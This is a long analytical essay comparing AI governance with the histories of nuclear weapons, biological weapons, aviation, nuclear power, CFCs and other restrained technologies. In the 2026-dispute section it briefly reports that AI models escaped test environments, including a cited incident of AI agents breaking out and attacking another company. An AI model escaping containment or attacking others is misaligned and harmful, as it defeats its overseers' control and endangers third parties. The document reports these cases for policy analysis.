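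Many close calls with nuclear weapons date from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. American officers planned an invasion of Cuba without knowing how many nuclear weapons Soviet forces already had there. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to escort it home carried nuclear weapons.

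The political scientist Scott Sagan found close calls with nuclear weapons in American military records for his book *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On the night of October 25, 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off a different alarm, the signal for pilots to board fighters armed with nuclear weapons. The pilots believed that war had begun, but an officer drove onto the runway and signalled to them to stop.

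Sagan used cases like this to test two theories about organisations that handle dangerous technologies. The first is that well-run organisations can make accidents extremely rare by adding backups, training staff and learning from mistakes. The second is that complicated systems with closely linked parts will sometimes fail in ways that nobody foresaw. Sagan concluded that the records fit the second theory better. He also found that backups can create new dangers. For example, the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, partly so that the crew could report whether the base still existed if it lost communications. In January 1968 a bomber on this duty crashed close to the base with four hydrogen bombs on board.

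A more favourable reading of the same history is that the safeguards may have worked, since no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. When a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, one of its bombs went through most of the steps needed to explode, but a switch designed to prevent an accidental explosion stayed in the safe position and prevented one. An engineer who later reviewed the accident was alarmed that the outcome had depended on one simple switch.

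An incident is some evidence of good management if a safeguard designed for the purpose stopped it from getting worse, but evidence of luck if it was stopped because an officer happened to have a car nearby. Benoît Pelopidas's *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017) argues that scholars and officials are overconfident about their ability to control nuclear crises, because they tend to credit good outcomes to control even when control had failed. *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a Chatham House report that Pelopidas helped compile, covers 13 cases of near use of nuclear weapons between 1962 and 2002. In several of these, someone averted disaster by using their own judgement instead of following procedure.

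Nobody can estimate the probability of nuclear war from these cases with much confidence, because historians don't know how many incidents remain secret, and participants have disputed how close some of the known ones came to war, including the one on the submarine. But the cases make it hard to treat the absence of nuclear war as simple proof of competence. Learning from the incidents was also difficult because military organisations kept many of them secret, sometimes from their own political leaders, so the people who could have fixed the underlying faults often did not know about them.

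### Biological weapons and a treaty without inspectors

On paper, the Biological Weapons Convention is more ambitious than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, because it allows no group of countries to keep their weapons. Members promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. The United States had already renounced its own in 1969, before the convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Nearly every country has since joined.

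But negotiators included no way to check whether members kept the promise. A country that suspected another of breaking it could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Klyman and Piliero note that still no global agency carries out inspections under the convention.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Part of the programme operated through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. The programme as a whole came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

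The truth emerged by means unrelated to the treaty. American officials suspected the real cause of the outbreak within a year but could not prove it. A senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme to British intelligence. In 1992, 20 years after the signing, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. A team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson later mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the facility.

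In 1978, a list of well-managed technologies could easily have included biological weapons, since the great powers had signed a treaty banning them and nobody was using them. This is a serious problem for arguments from past success, because where nobody can check compliance, a clean record may only mean that the violations are still secret.

Inspecting for biological weapons would have been difficult even with political will. A vaccine factory and a weapons factory use much the same fermenters. Inspectors can track plutonium by weighing what enters and leaves a building, but this doesn't work for bacteria, because a sample small enough to fit in a pocket can grow into a large stock in days or weeks. Governments began negotiating a system of declarations and visits in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial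 secrets.

The convention has still been worth having. Countries that complied destroyed real weapons, and no government now openly claims a right to own them. No state is known to have carried out a large-scale biological attack since 1972. How far the treaty explains this is unclear. As with nuclear weapons, restraint was easiest for those who did not much want the weapons, and generals had their own reasons to dislike biological weapons, which act slowly and can infect the side that uses them.

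### Aviation and the lessons of crashes

Of the four cases, aviation gives the most reason to hope for safe use. Governments have had some common rules since the Paris Convention of 1919, 16 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, but flying took much longer to become safe. The Chicago Convention of 1944 led to a permanent UN body, the International Civil Aviation Organization, in 1947, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*.

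In *Airline Safety: Still Getting Better?* (2024), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra measured the improvement by calculating the number of passenger boardings on commercial flights worldwide for each passenger killed in an accident or attack.

| Period | Boardings per passenger death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
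| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk of death per boarding fell by a factor of 39, halving about every nine years. At the 1968–1977 rate, the more than 4 billion boardings in 2019 would have led to over 11,000 deaths. The figures do not include the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 241 of the 242 people on board. Barnett and Reig Torra also found that the risk was still more than 30 times as high in the most dangerous group of countries as in the safest.

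Aviation owes much of its safety record to certification and accident investigation. Before an airline can use a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer must show a government authority that the design meets detailed safety standards. For large airliners, the usual standard is that a failure that would cause a crash must be expected less than once in a billion flight hours. After a crash, investigators look for the cause and publish what they find. Under international rules, the sole purpose of these investigations is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, so that pilots and engineers have less reason to hide mistakes.

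Certification depends on what engineers already know, and much of that knowledge came from crashes. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, met the standards of its day. In January 1954 one broke up near the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets but started flying them again in March, before anyone had found the cause. About two weeks later another broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people. Investigators then put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside to simulate thousands of flights, until the metal cracked. Manufacturers everywhere learned about metal fatigue from the investigation.

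Aviation learned other lessons from fatal accidents. In 1972 alone, airliner accidents killed more than 2,000 people worldwide. In 1977 two jumbo jets collided in fog on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people, after one captain began his take-off without clearance. Airlines then trained junior crew to challenge their captains, and regulators set stricter wording for radio messages. Hassan Shahidi, the head of the Flight Safety Foundation, told The Straits Times that aviation had learned through accidents and urged the AI industry to build its safety system without waiting for a catastrophe.

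His advice is sensible, but it would require AI companies to do something that aviation did not manage. Jonathan Zhang of the Singapore AI Association, who is more optimistic, argues that AI can make in a few years the progress that took aviation most of a century, because people now know what a good safety system looks like. They do know how to organise investigations and independent testing, but they know much less about what the tests should look for in an AI model, and people in aviation learned what to test for largely from crashes.

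Airlines eventually learned to study mistakes that nearly caused accidents, as well as crashes. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report such mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and people who report unintentional violations usually avoid a penalty. The large number of flights also helps, because a dangerous habit that causes one crash in ten million flights will produce many smaller incidents first. Military secrecy, by contrast, made it harder to learn from near misses with nuclear weapons.

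Even in aviation, regulators can fail to learn from one crash in time to prevent the next. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after software, relying on one faulty sensor, repeatedly pushed the nose down. American regulators left the aircraft in service while Boeing worked on a fix, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia for much the same reason. The two crashes killed 346 people. Certification had also failed, because Boeing had not told regulators enough about how powerful the software had become. The 737 MAX is probably a closer guide to AI than most of aviation's history, because the fault lay in software that acted on its own and that pilots did not know about.

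Alan Tan, who studies aviation law at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that nobody disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, but there is little agreement on how far to put safety first in AI. Airlines wanted safe aircraft because passengers could see crashes and refuse to fly. Someone harmed by another person's use of an AI model may not be a customer of the company that made it, and so may have no business to withdraw.

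### Nuclear power and peer review

Aircraft crashed often enough for engineers to learn from dozens of accidents a year. Reactor accidents are much rarer, and a single bad one can turn the public against the whole industry.

On March 28, 1979, a minor cooling fault at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania led to a partial meltdown. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators, misled by their instruments, shut off emergency cooling water. Almost the same thing had happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio 18 months earlier, but there the reactor was running at low power and an operator spotted the open valve. Engineers at the company that had built both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

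The accident at Three Mile Island released little radiation and killed nobody. Public support for nuclear energy in the United States still fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979, according to Akhil Bhardwaj of the University of Bath in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*. Owners of well-run plants realised that a badly run one could ruin them too. In December 1979, nine months after the accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

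INPO sends teams of experienced staff, many of them from other companies, to watch operators at work and compare each plant with the best ones. It collects reports of faults and passes them on, so that a warning like the one from Davis-Besse reaches everyone. It also grades each plant and shares the grades with other companies' chief executives, but not with the public. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

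Plants became more reliable after this. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. Over roughly the same period, the reactors' output rose from under 60% of capacity to nearly 90%.

These figures do not isolate INPO's effect. Every American nuclear operator joined, so there is no comparison group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, imposed many new requirements after the accident, and electricity market reforms in the 1990s gave owners more reason to keep plants running. The timing and size of the improvement suggest that INPO helped, but it is hard to say by how much. INPO also did not catch every problem. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The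 corrosion had gone on for years without INPO's reviewers or federal inspectors noticing.

The best evidence on how peer pressure worked comes from the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which the political scientist Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board condemning its management, and the company's top executives left. Private criticism seems to have become effective once a public authority had shown it would act.

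The Soviet Union had nothing like this system. At Chernobyl in April 1986, operators running a test did not know that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power under certain conditions. Some Soviet specialists had learned this from a 1975 accident near Leningrad and later tests, but the authorities had kept it from most operators. After Chernobyl, nuclear companies founded a worldwide association in 1989 that copied INPO's peer reviews.

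That association did not prevent the Fukushima disaster of March 2011. Three reactors melted down after a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off power to the cooling systems. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated in 2008 that a wave could exceed 15 metres, far above what the plant could withstand, but had not strengthened its defences. A Japanese parliamentary commission called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the company, the regulators and the government. By the time of the disaster, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and five had melted down, including the three at Fukushima. That is roughly one meltdown per 2,900 reactor-years, while a common safety target was no more than one per 10,000.

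Newer and better-run reactors are safer than this average. But although the industry had peer review, inspectors and three decades of lessons from Three Mile Island, a company knew about a danger and did not act on it.

### The 2026 dispute over nuclear lessons

People drew on both nuclear histories in arguing about AI in 2026. David Victor, a professor of public policy at the University of California, San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September for copying INPO. He says regulation can be used to learn about new risks or to punish companies that break rules. INPO does the first, and he thinks AI companies should begin there, with a small group of large firms working in the United States whose experts would review one another. He welcomes a recent call for embedded evaluators inside AI companies as a step in the same direction, but says it lacks the independence such a system needs.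 Victor sits on INPO's advisory board, and his article gives no figures for INPO's effect on safety.

Victor's proposal has a better chance than a worldwide treaty because it needs few participants. But some of the conditions that helped INPO are missing. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so a company lost little by showing another how it ran a reactor. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and Victor acknowledges that they will be reluctant to lend their best people or expose their secrets. He expects enough worried engineers would work for the new body directly.

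Victor also argues that industries regulate themselves partly because they fear stricter government rules, and he suspects that the American government can no longer make that threat credible. Writing in Live Science, Bhardwaj also recommends the nuclear industry as a model, but argues that private coordination works only inside a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. The Peach Bottom case supports Bhardwaj. If both are right, an AI version of INPO would need a stronger government behind it than Victor thinks the United States has.

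The *Foreign Affairs* essay is about weapons, so it does not directly contradict Victor. According to *Norocul se poate epuiza* ("Luck can run out"), a report by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24, the essay mainly argues that people who cite the nuclear record overstate its success. It adds that governments built and controlled nuclear weapons, whereas private companies with strong commercial motives are developing AI. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. AI companies have disclosed that models escaped from test environments, but these incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not yet caused large-scale harm.

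Victor agrees that the AI incidents so far are probably not enough to produce serious self-regulation. History only partly supports the idea that self-regulation depends on a disaster. The Baruch Plan failed even after Hiroshima, so an enormous shock may not be enough. The nuclear power industry reorganised within nine months of Three Mile Island, although nobody died in the accident. It did so because companies expected to be harmed by one another's mistakes, and an AI accident could create the same expectation without being a catastrophe.

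Gibbons writes in War on the Rocks that armies guard nuclear weapons and fit them with systems to prevent unauthorised use, while AI companies make money by distributing their models as widely as they can. She cites a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, as a sign of how hard AI is to contain. She adds that voters elect the American president, who can order a nuclear launch, and Congress can impeach him, but the executives who decide whether to release a model have no such mandate. She would therefore use the nuclear comparison as a standard that AI companies fail to meet rather than as a reason for confidence.

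Her standard makes most sense for models that could do as much damage as a nuclear weapon. Applying it to every chatbot would prohibit a lot of harmless use. If someone can work out what to certify, the aviation approach of certifying a product and then allowing millions of people to use it suits most AI better.

Writers also disagree about rivalry between countries. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth notes that rivals who face each other repeatedly can learn to cooperate, and he credits this for the stability of the Cold War. He doubts that AI will allow it, because the technology changes too quickly. He prefers the economist Thomas Schelling's picture of two enemies holding matches in a room full of petrol, where either could start a fire by accident. But Schelling was describing the Cold War, so his picture suggests that nuclear weapons were more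 dangerous than talk of stability implies. Even if it also fits AI, it does not show that AI is harder to manage than nuclear weapons were.

Some strategists want to recreate for AI the mutual vulnerability that preceded the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), included in Hatz's review, propose that countries deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the computing facilities it would require. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad AI agreement until they share an idea of what stability would mean. With nuclear weapons, they took more than two decades to reach that point and went through the Cuban missile crisis along the way.

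In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is more urgent and harder than building international frameworks. In the nuclear cases, domestic governance mostly came first. The United States put fissile material under federal ownership in 1946, long before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and American companies founded INPO ten years before its worldwide counterpart. Aviation is an exception, since governments signed the Paris Convention seven years before the United States had a federal law on air safety.

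## Comparative studies of technologies that were delayed, restricted or abandoned

The history of a single technology rarely shows which circumstances made restraint possible, so a few researchers have compared several technologies that people delayed, restricted or abandoned. Their work is mainly about stopping or slowing a technology, and less about using one safely. Most looked for cases where restraint had already happened, which limits what they can conclude about AI.

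### Three valuable technologies that people held back

In its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, set out to collect cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but did not pursue it because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers gathered candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then chose promising ones to study. Jeffrey Heninger published studies of three of them in March 2023.

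Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) examines geoengineering by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet. It estimates the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century, yet no country does it. Until 2006 climate scientists treated the subject as taboo and published only one or two papers on it a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing annually. Outdoor tests were still very difficult because most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, funders rarely paid for research, and environmental groups campaigned against individual experiments. Researchers planned two outdoor aerosol experiments between 2010 and March 2023, and neither took place. Without test results, governments were unwilling to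 use the method, and opponents could cite the lack of evidence that it was safe.

Not everyone has shown this restraint. Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* describes how the start-up Make Sunsets launched balloons filled with sulphur dioxide over Mexico in April 2022. The amounts were far too small to affect the climate, but the launch showed that a norm among scientists does not bind an entrepreneur. Undark's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024) still described the field as limited to modelling and a handful of small outdoor experiments.

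Nuclear power is a better case for finding causes, because countries with access to the same technology made different choices. In AI Impacts' companion study (2023), Heninger compared France, which gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors, with three countries that turned away from nuclear power. Italy voted against it in 1987, after Chernobyl, and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. Germany decided on its final phase-out after Fukushima. The United States never banned reactors, but regulators kept tightening the rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those from the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build.

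To estimate what the United States gave up, Heninger supposed that a fifth of its electricity, about 800 terawatt-hours a year, came from nuclear power instead of coal. He also assumed that under better regulation nuclear power would be $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, saving $16 billion a year. Coal kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, so the switch would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year. Replacing natural gas instead would prevent about 2,000 deaths a year and save little money. The $20 figure is a rough guess based on conflicting cost estimates, but the death estimates do not depend on it.

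Heninger's other case was human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a trial vaccine and then deliberately infect them. These trials can show within about two months whether a vaccine works. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a campaign group found 38,000 people willing to take part, but researchers ran the first challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts (2023) estimated that faster challenge trials could have made vaccines available two months earlier. The pandemic cost the United States an estimated $10–22 trillion over 25 months, or $0.8–1.8 trillion for an average two months. This case is less clear-cut than the others because researchers have used challenge trials for dozens of other diseases.

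### Norms, blame and accidents

Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from the three studies in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023). He thinks social norms did much to restrain the technologies, especially where they supported enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would be fined, but it would also lose its standing among doctors and might not survive.

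The regulators' incentives mattered too. In the United States, ethics committees called institutional review boards must approve medical research on people. A board gets the blame if it approves a trial that goes badly, but the researchers get the credit if the trial leads to a great discovery. Nobody holds the board responsible for deaths that a rejected trial would have prevented. Boards therefore have good reason to be cautious even when delay does great harm to everyone else.

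Opponents of these technologies often cite memorable accidents and scandals, such as Fukushima and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades. Korzekwa isn't sure how much such events cause opposition and how much they just give existing opponents good examples. The Italian votes at least suggest that timing matters. In a 2011 referendum held shortly after Fukushima, 94% of voters rejected a later government's plan for new reactors. But public memory fades, or other worries take its place. Coda Story reports that the Italian cabinet has since approved a draft law that could bring nuclear power back.

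Restrictions on use also slowed the development of the technologies. Companies normally learn to build things more cheaply as they build more of them, and nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970. Once American companies were building few reactors, they had little chance to learn. Korzekwa is unsure whether restricting use would slow AI development in the same way, because developers might be able to make dangerous systems without selling many products first.

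### A large prize that nobody could collect

Korzekwa thinks the biggest weakness of these cases is that the decision-makers might not have gained much by choosing differently. Cooling the planet through geoengineering would be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but Heninger put the net gain to a large country at roughly $10 billion a year. The benefits of cleaner air from nuclear power go to the public rather than to the company that builds the reactor. Heninger thought that two extra months of vaccine sales could have earned Pfizer or Moderna billions of dollars, but Korzekwa doubted it because demand was not changing that quickly. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than the value of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make AI harder to resist.

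He also doubts that success on this scale would be enough. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants produces about half as much waste, but if one AI system could endanger the whole world, a policy that prevented all but one such system would fail. Inspectors would also find it hard to tell a data centre training a new AI model from one updating a search engine, whereas a reactor under construction is easy to spot.

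The cases also fit awkwardly with the argument from past success because, however valuable the technologies were, it is hard to read the cases as good evidence of both strong self-control and good judgement. Heninger believes that geoengineering carries much less risk than unchecked climate change, and Korzekwa calls public support for the current nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken". If they are right, societies were able to resist valuable technologies but bad at choosing which ones to resist. *Why I Oppose Solar Geoengineering*, in Breakthrough Journal, instead questions whether even research is wise, partly on the grounds that climate change has so far had only marginal effects on societies. If that is right, restraint was sensible, but the temptation was also smaller than Heninger supposed.

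### Pauses of about fifty years

Heninger later used his cases to dispute the common belief that a long halt to AI would require a global police state or lead to economic collapse. He imagines telling someone in 1978 that the United States would build no new nuclear plants until 2023. That person might have predicted a nuclear war or a dictatorship, but ordinary regulation was enough, and the rest of the economy kept growing. He therefore thinks people should give more weight to a dull future in which rules stifle one field and society gets by.

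Most of the global pauses he knows of have lasted about 50 years. He considers them useful evidence about a 100-year pause but much weaker evidence about a 1,000-year one. He also says that most technologies never face a ban, and that bans on frightening ones sometimes work but take concerted effort.

Heninger lists three ways in which AI may be harder to restrict than earlier technologies, and answers each. Researchers can work on AI remotely, but governments can still prosecute them where they live. People can send a finished system anywhere as software, but most proposals would regulate the hardware needed to train powerful models. AI could also make whoever adopts it very rich, but policymakers have to rely on other people's claims about that, and they have heard similar promises about many technologies. He adds that at several stages of the chip supply chain, only a few companies can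 do cutting-edge work, so few people would have to cooperate for regulation to succeed. Better algorithms could reduce the need for chips, though he expects algorithmic progress to slow if money and talent leave the field.

These replies are most convincing for systems that nobody has built yet. Heninger himself says that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop other countries from copying an existing technology. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further, arguing that once developers have trained a catastrophically dangerous model, checking that they have deleted every copy would be prohibitively hard. Governments would then have to restrict the hardware that can run the model as well as the hardware that can train one. The American pause on reactors was easier in this respect, because existing plants could keep running without making new ones simpler to build.

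### The recombinant-DNA pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that altered microbes might escape and cause cancer. In 1974 a committee of scientists asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments until they understood the risks better. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the American research organisation RAND, quotes the biochemist Paul Berg, who recalled that academic and industrial laboratories universally observed the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, including lawyers, journalists and five Soviet scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that research should resume with restrictions.

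American guidelines then prohibited some especially dangerous experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to halt advanced AI, cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may accept bans on their own research. It is good evidence of that, but the scientists gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted well under a year, involved a small community, and came before anyone had built an industry on the technique. The scientists also expected, correctly, that they would resume their work.

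The pause held among scientists who published their work and wanted their colleagues' respect, but secret laboratories mattered too. While Soviet delegates joined the consensus at Asilomar, their government was building up Biopreparat, which later used genetic engineering to develop weapons.

Vermeer contrasts this with later attempts to restrain the editing of human embryos. In 2015 scientists called for a moratorium on changes that a child would pass on to its descendants. Three years later a Chinese researcher announced the first babies with edited genomes. Other scientists had known about his work and had not stopped him. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. When scientists again called for a moratorium in 2019, this time a global one, several leading researchers opposed it. Vermeer attributes the difference partly to subject matter. People at Asilomar discussed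 a narrow set of technical safety problems, whereas the debate on embryos also involved ethics, more money and many more groups. Comparing two pauses in one field is more informative than studying either alone, although the field had changed a great deal in 40 years.

### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chemical companies sold CFC gases for decades as refrigerants and in spray cans, so giving them up meant ending an established business. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments soon strengthened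 this to a full phase-out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined the protocol.

The Montreal Protocol had several advantages. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies could develop substitutes and sell them to the same customers, so a ban that applied to all their competitors would not necessarily hurt their business. The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay to switch. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced it largely to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

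Among the restrictions studied, the phase-out of CFCs is probably the strongest example of governments cooperating to end a profitable activity. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists CFCs as a plausible case that the group has not investigated. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning, and the Antarctic ozone layer will probably not recover fully until the 2060s. People had time to correct the mistake because the damage built up slowly. A substitute also has to do the same job. A company asked to give up its most capable AI model would be more willing to follow this precedent if a safer model could earn nearly as much.

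### Projects that few people remember

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas suspects that researchers undercount cases of technological restraint. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he points out that people remember the weapons countries built better than the ones they didn't. Historians may also assume that an abandoned idea could never have worked. His examples include weather-control programmes that ended after the Vietnam War, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and an unbuilt bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

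The reasons varied widely. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Political infighting delayed Soviet long-range missiles. Maas found that treaties, public opinion or genuine concern about risks were the reason in only a few cases. He finds this encouraging because it suggests there are many ways to slow a technology. It gives less support to the argument from past success, because a society that avoids a danger through a misunderstanding or a budget dispute has not managed that danger.

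Missing cases can also lead researchers to overcount restraint. Many proposed inventions are useless or cost too much, and counting them all as restraint would greatly exaggerate how often people give up something valuable. Maas recognises that motives are hard to establish. He also names features that helped restraint in the past and that AI has less of or lacks: a long development path with no profitable products along the way, a single institution in charge, and public aversion. He concludes that history offers no blueprint for reliable AI policy, though he thinks the historical record of restraint is better than people expected at the time.

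### RAND's four analogues

Vermeer's report, which examines more than restraint, compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He chose these technologies mainly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI, and partly because they differ from one another. His main comparison uses four characteristics.

| Technology | Safety or security risk | Military and civilian uses | High barriers to entry | Controllable physical assets |
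|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Decreasing over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Agreement about the danger also varied. Governments broadly agreed that nuclear weapons were dangerous, and the biologists at Asilomar shared a view of the risks of genetic engineering. American officials and software companies never reached a lasting agreement on encryption. On AI, Vermeer sees no consensus comparable to the one among genetic engineers, and he notes that people, including many of the signatories, promptly ignored a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments.

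He describes AI as "like all these examples, and none of them", and his advice therefore depends on how it develops. If dangerous AI needs large resources and equipment that can be monitored, governments could borrow from nuclear controls. If AI poses little risk, the internet is a better model, with private groups setting most of the standards. If dangerous AI becomes cheap and widely accessible, he prefers the approach used for genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies help researchers agree on limits.

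This is a sensible way to choose what to study, but four cases cannot show which characteristic determined the outcome. Encryption, whose controls largely failed, is the only case without controllable physical assets. It is also the only one in which Vermeer sees a strong conflict between security and economic interests. Either difference could explain the failure. The table's "No" for military uses of genetic engineering describes policy at the time of Asilomar and excludes biological weapons, so the Soviet programme does not contradict it.

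Vermeer defines a governance failure as a widely regretted outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. By this definition, a technology with no controls can't have a governance failure, however much harm it does. This makes the internet's record look better than it might under a broader definition.

Researchers disagree about which cases count as successes. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) counts export controls on encryption as a success because they slowed its spread to hostile states, while Vermeer calls them a cautionary tale. Vermeer also treats the gene-edited babies as a failure, but Heninger includes human genetic modification among successful restraints because only one researcher is known to have done it.

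### Other uses of history

A defender of historical comparison could reply that none of this matters much, because an analogy can be useful without predicting anything. Hatz makes the best case for this view in her review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

In these works, nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about rivalry, as well as warnings and policy options. Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined ideas from arms races and patent races in a model of competition over AI, in which spending on safety can increase danger if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. Ord (2022) studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that a leading AI developer should not count on secrecy to give it time for safety work at the end. The precedent of the Baruch Plan makes similarly ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

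These are good reasons to read nuclear history, but they do not support the argument that past successes carry over to AI. A concept can describe a race whether it ends peacefully or in disaster. The fact that governments once considered an option does not show that it would work. Warnings come mostly from failures. They could still make success more likely if AI developers and governments act on them, but optimism would then depend on evidence that they are doing so, not on the earlier record.

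Hatz included only works that drew on nuclear history to offer insights for AI governance or risk, and left out those that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or making recommendations. Most of the researchers in her sample had therefore already found the comparison useful. Her review shows how researchers use the comparison, but not how often it leads them to correct conclusions.

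Past cases can also suggest steps that a planner would otherwise miss, even if nobody knows how often those steps succeed. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* describes a workshop that combined history with backcasting, in which participants imagine a future and work backwards to the steps that could lead there.

### Why a list of successes gives no base rate

Both optimists and advocates of a halt tend to list successes. *AI Regulation and Capitalist Growth* (2025) cites aviation, biotechnology and the internet to argue that balanced, adaptive regulation has often let new industries thrive. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites American rules on medicines, housing, nuclear power and hairdressing, and concludes that humanity can certainly impede technological progress. These examples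 show that restriction is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

A list of technologies that governments successfully restricted doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Twenty successes are a success rate of 80% if governments tried to restrict 25 technologies, but only 10% if they tried to restrict 200. Failed attempts are not hard to find. In 1139 a church council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, but armies kept using them. In 1899 several European powers agreed not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, but less than 20 years later both sides were firing them in the First World War.

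A proper sample would include attempts at restriction whether or not they succeeded. A researcher could search treaty drafts, legislative records and scientific journals for every technology that a national government or leading scientific body proposed to ban, pause or restrict between, for example, 1900 and 1990. She would define success beforehand, follow each technology for 30 years, and have people who did not know her hypothesis judge the outcomes. She would also record how much the people who held back could have gained from the technology, since a ban on something nobody wants proves little. Even this sample would miss secret projects, secret violations and dangerous technologies that nobody thought to restrict.

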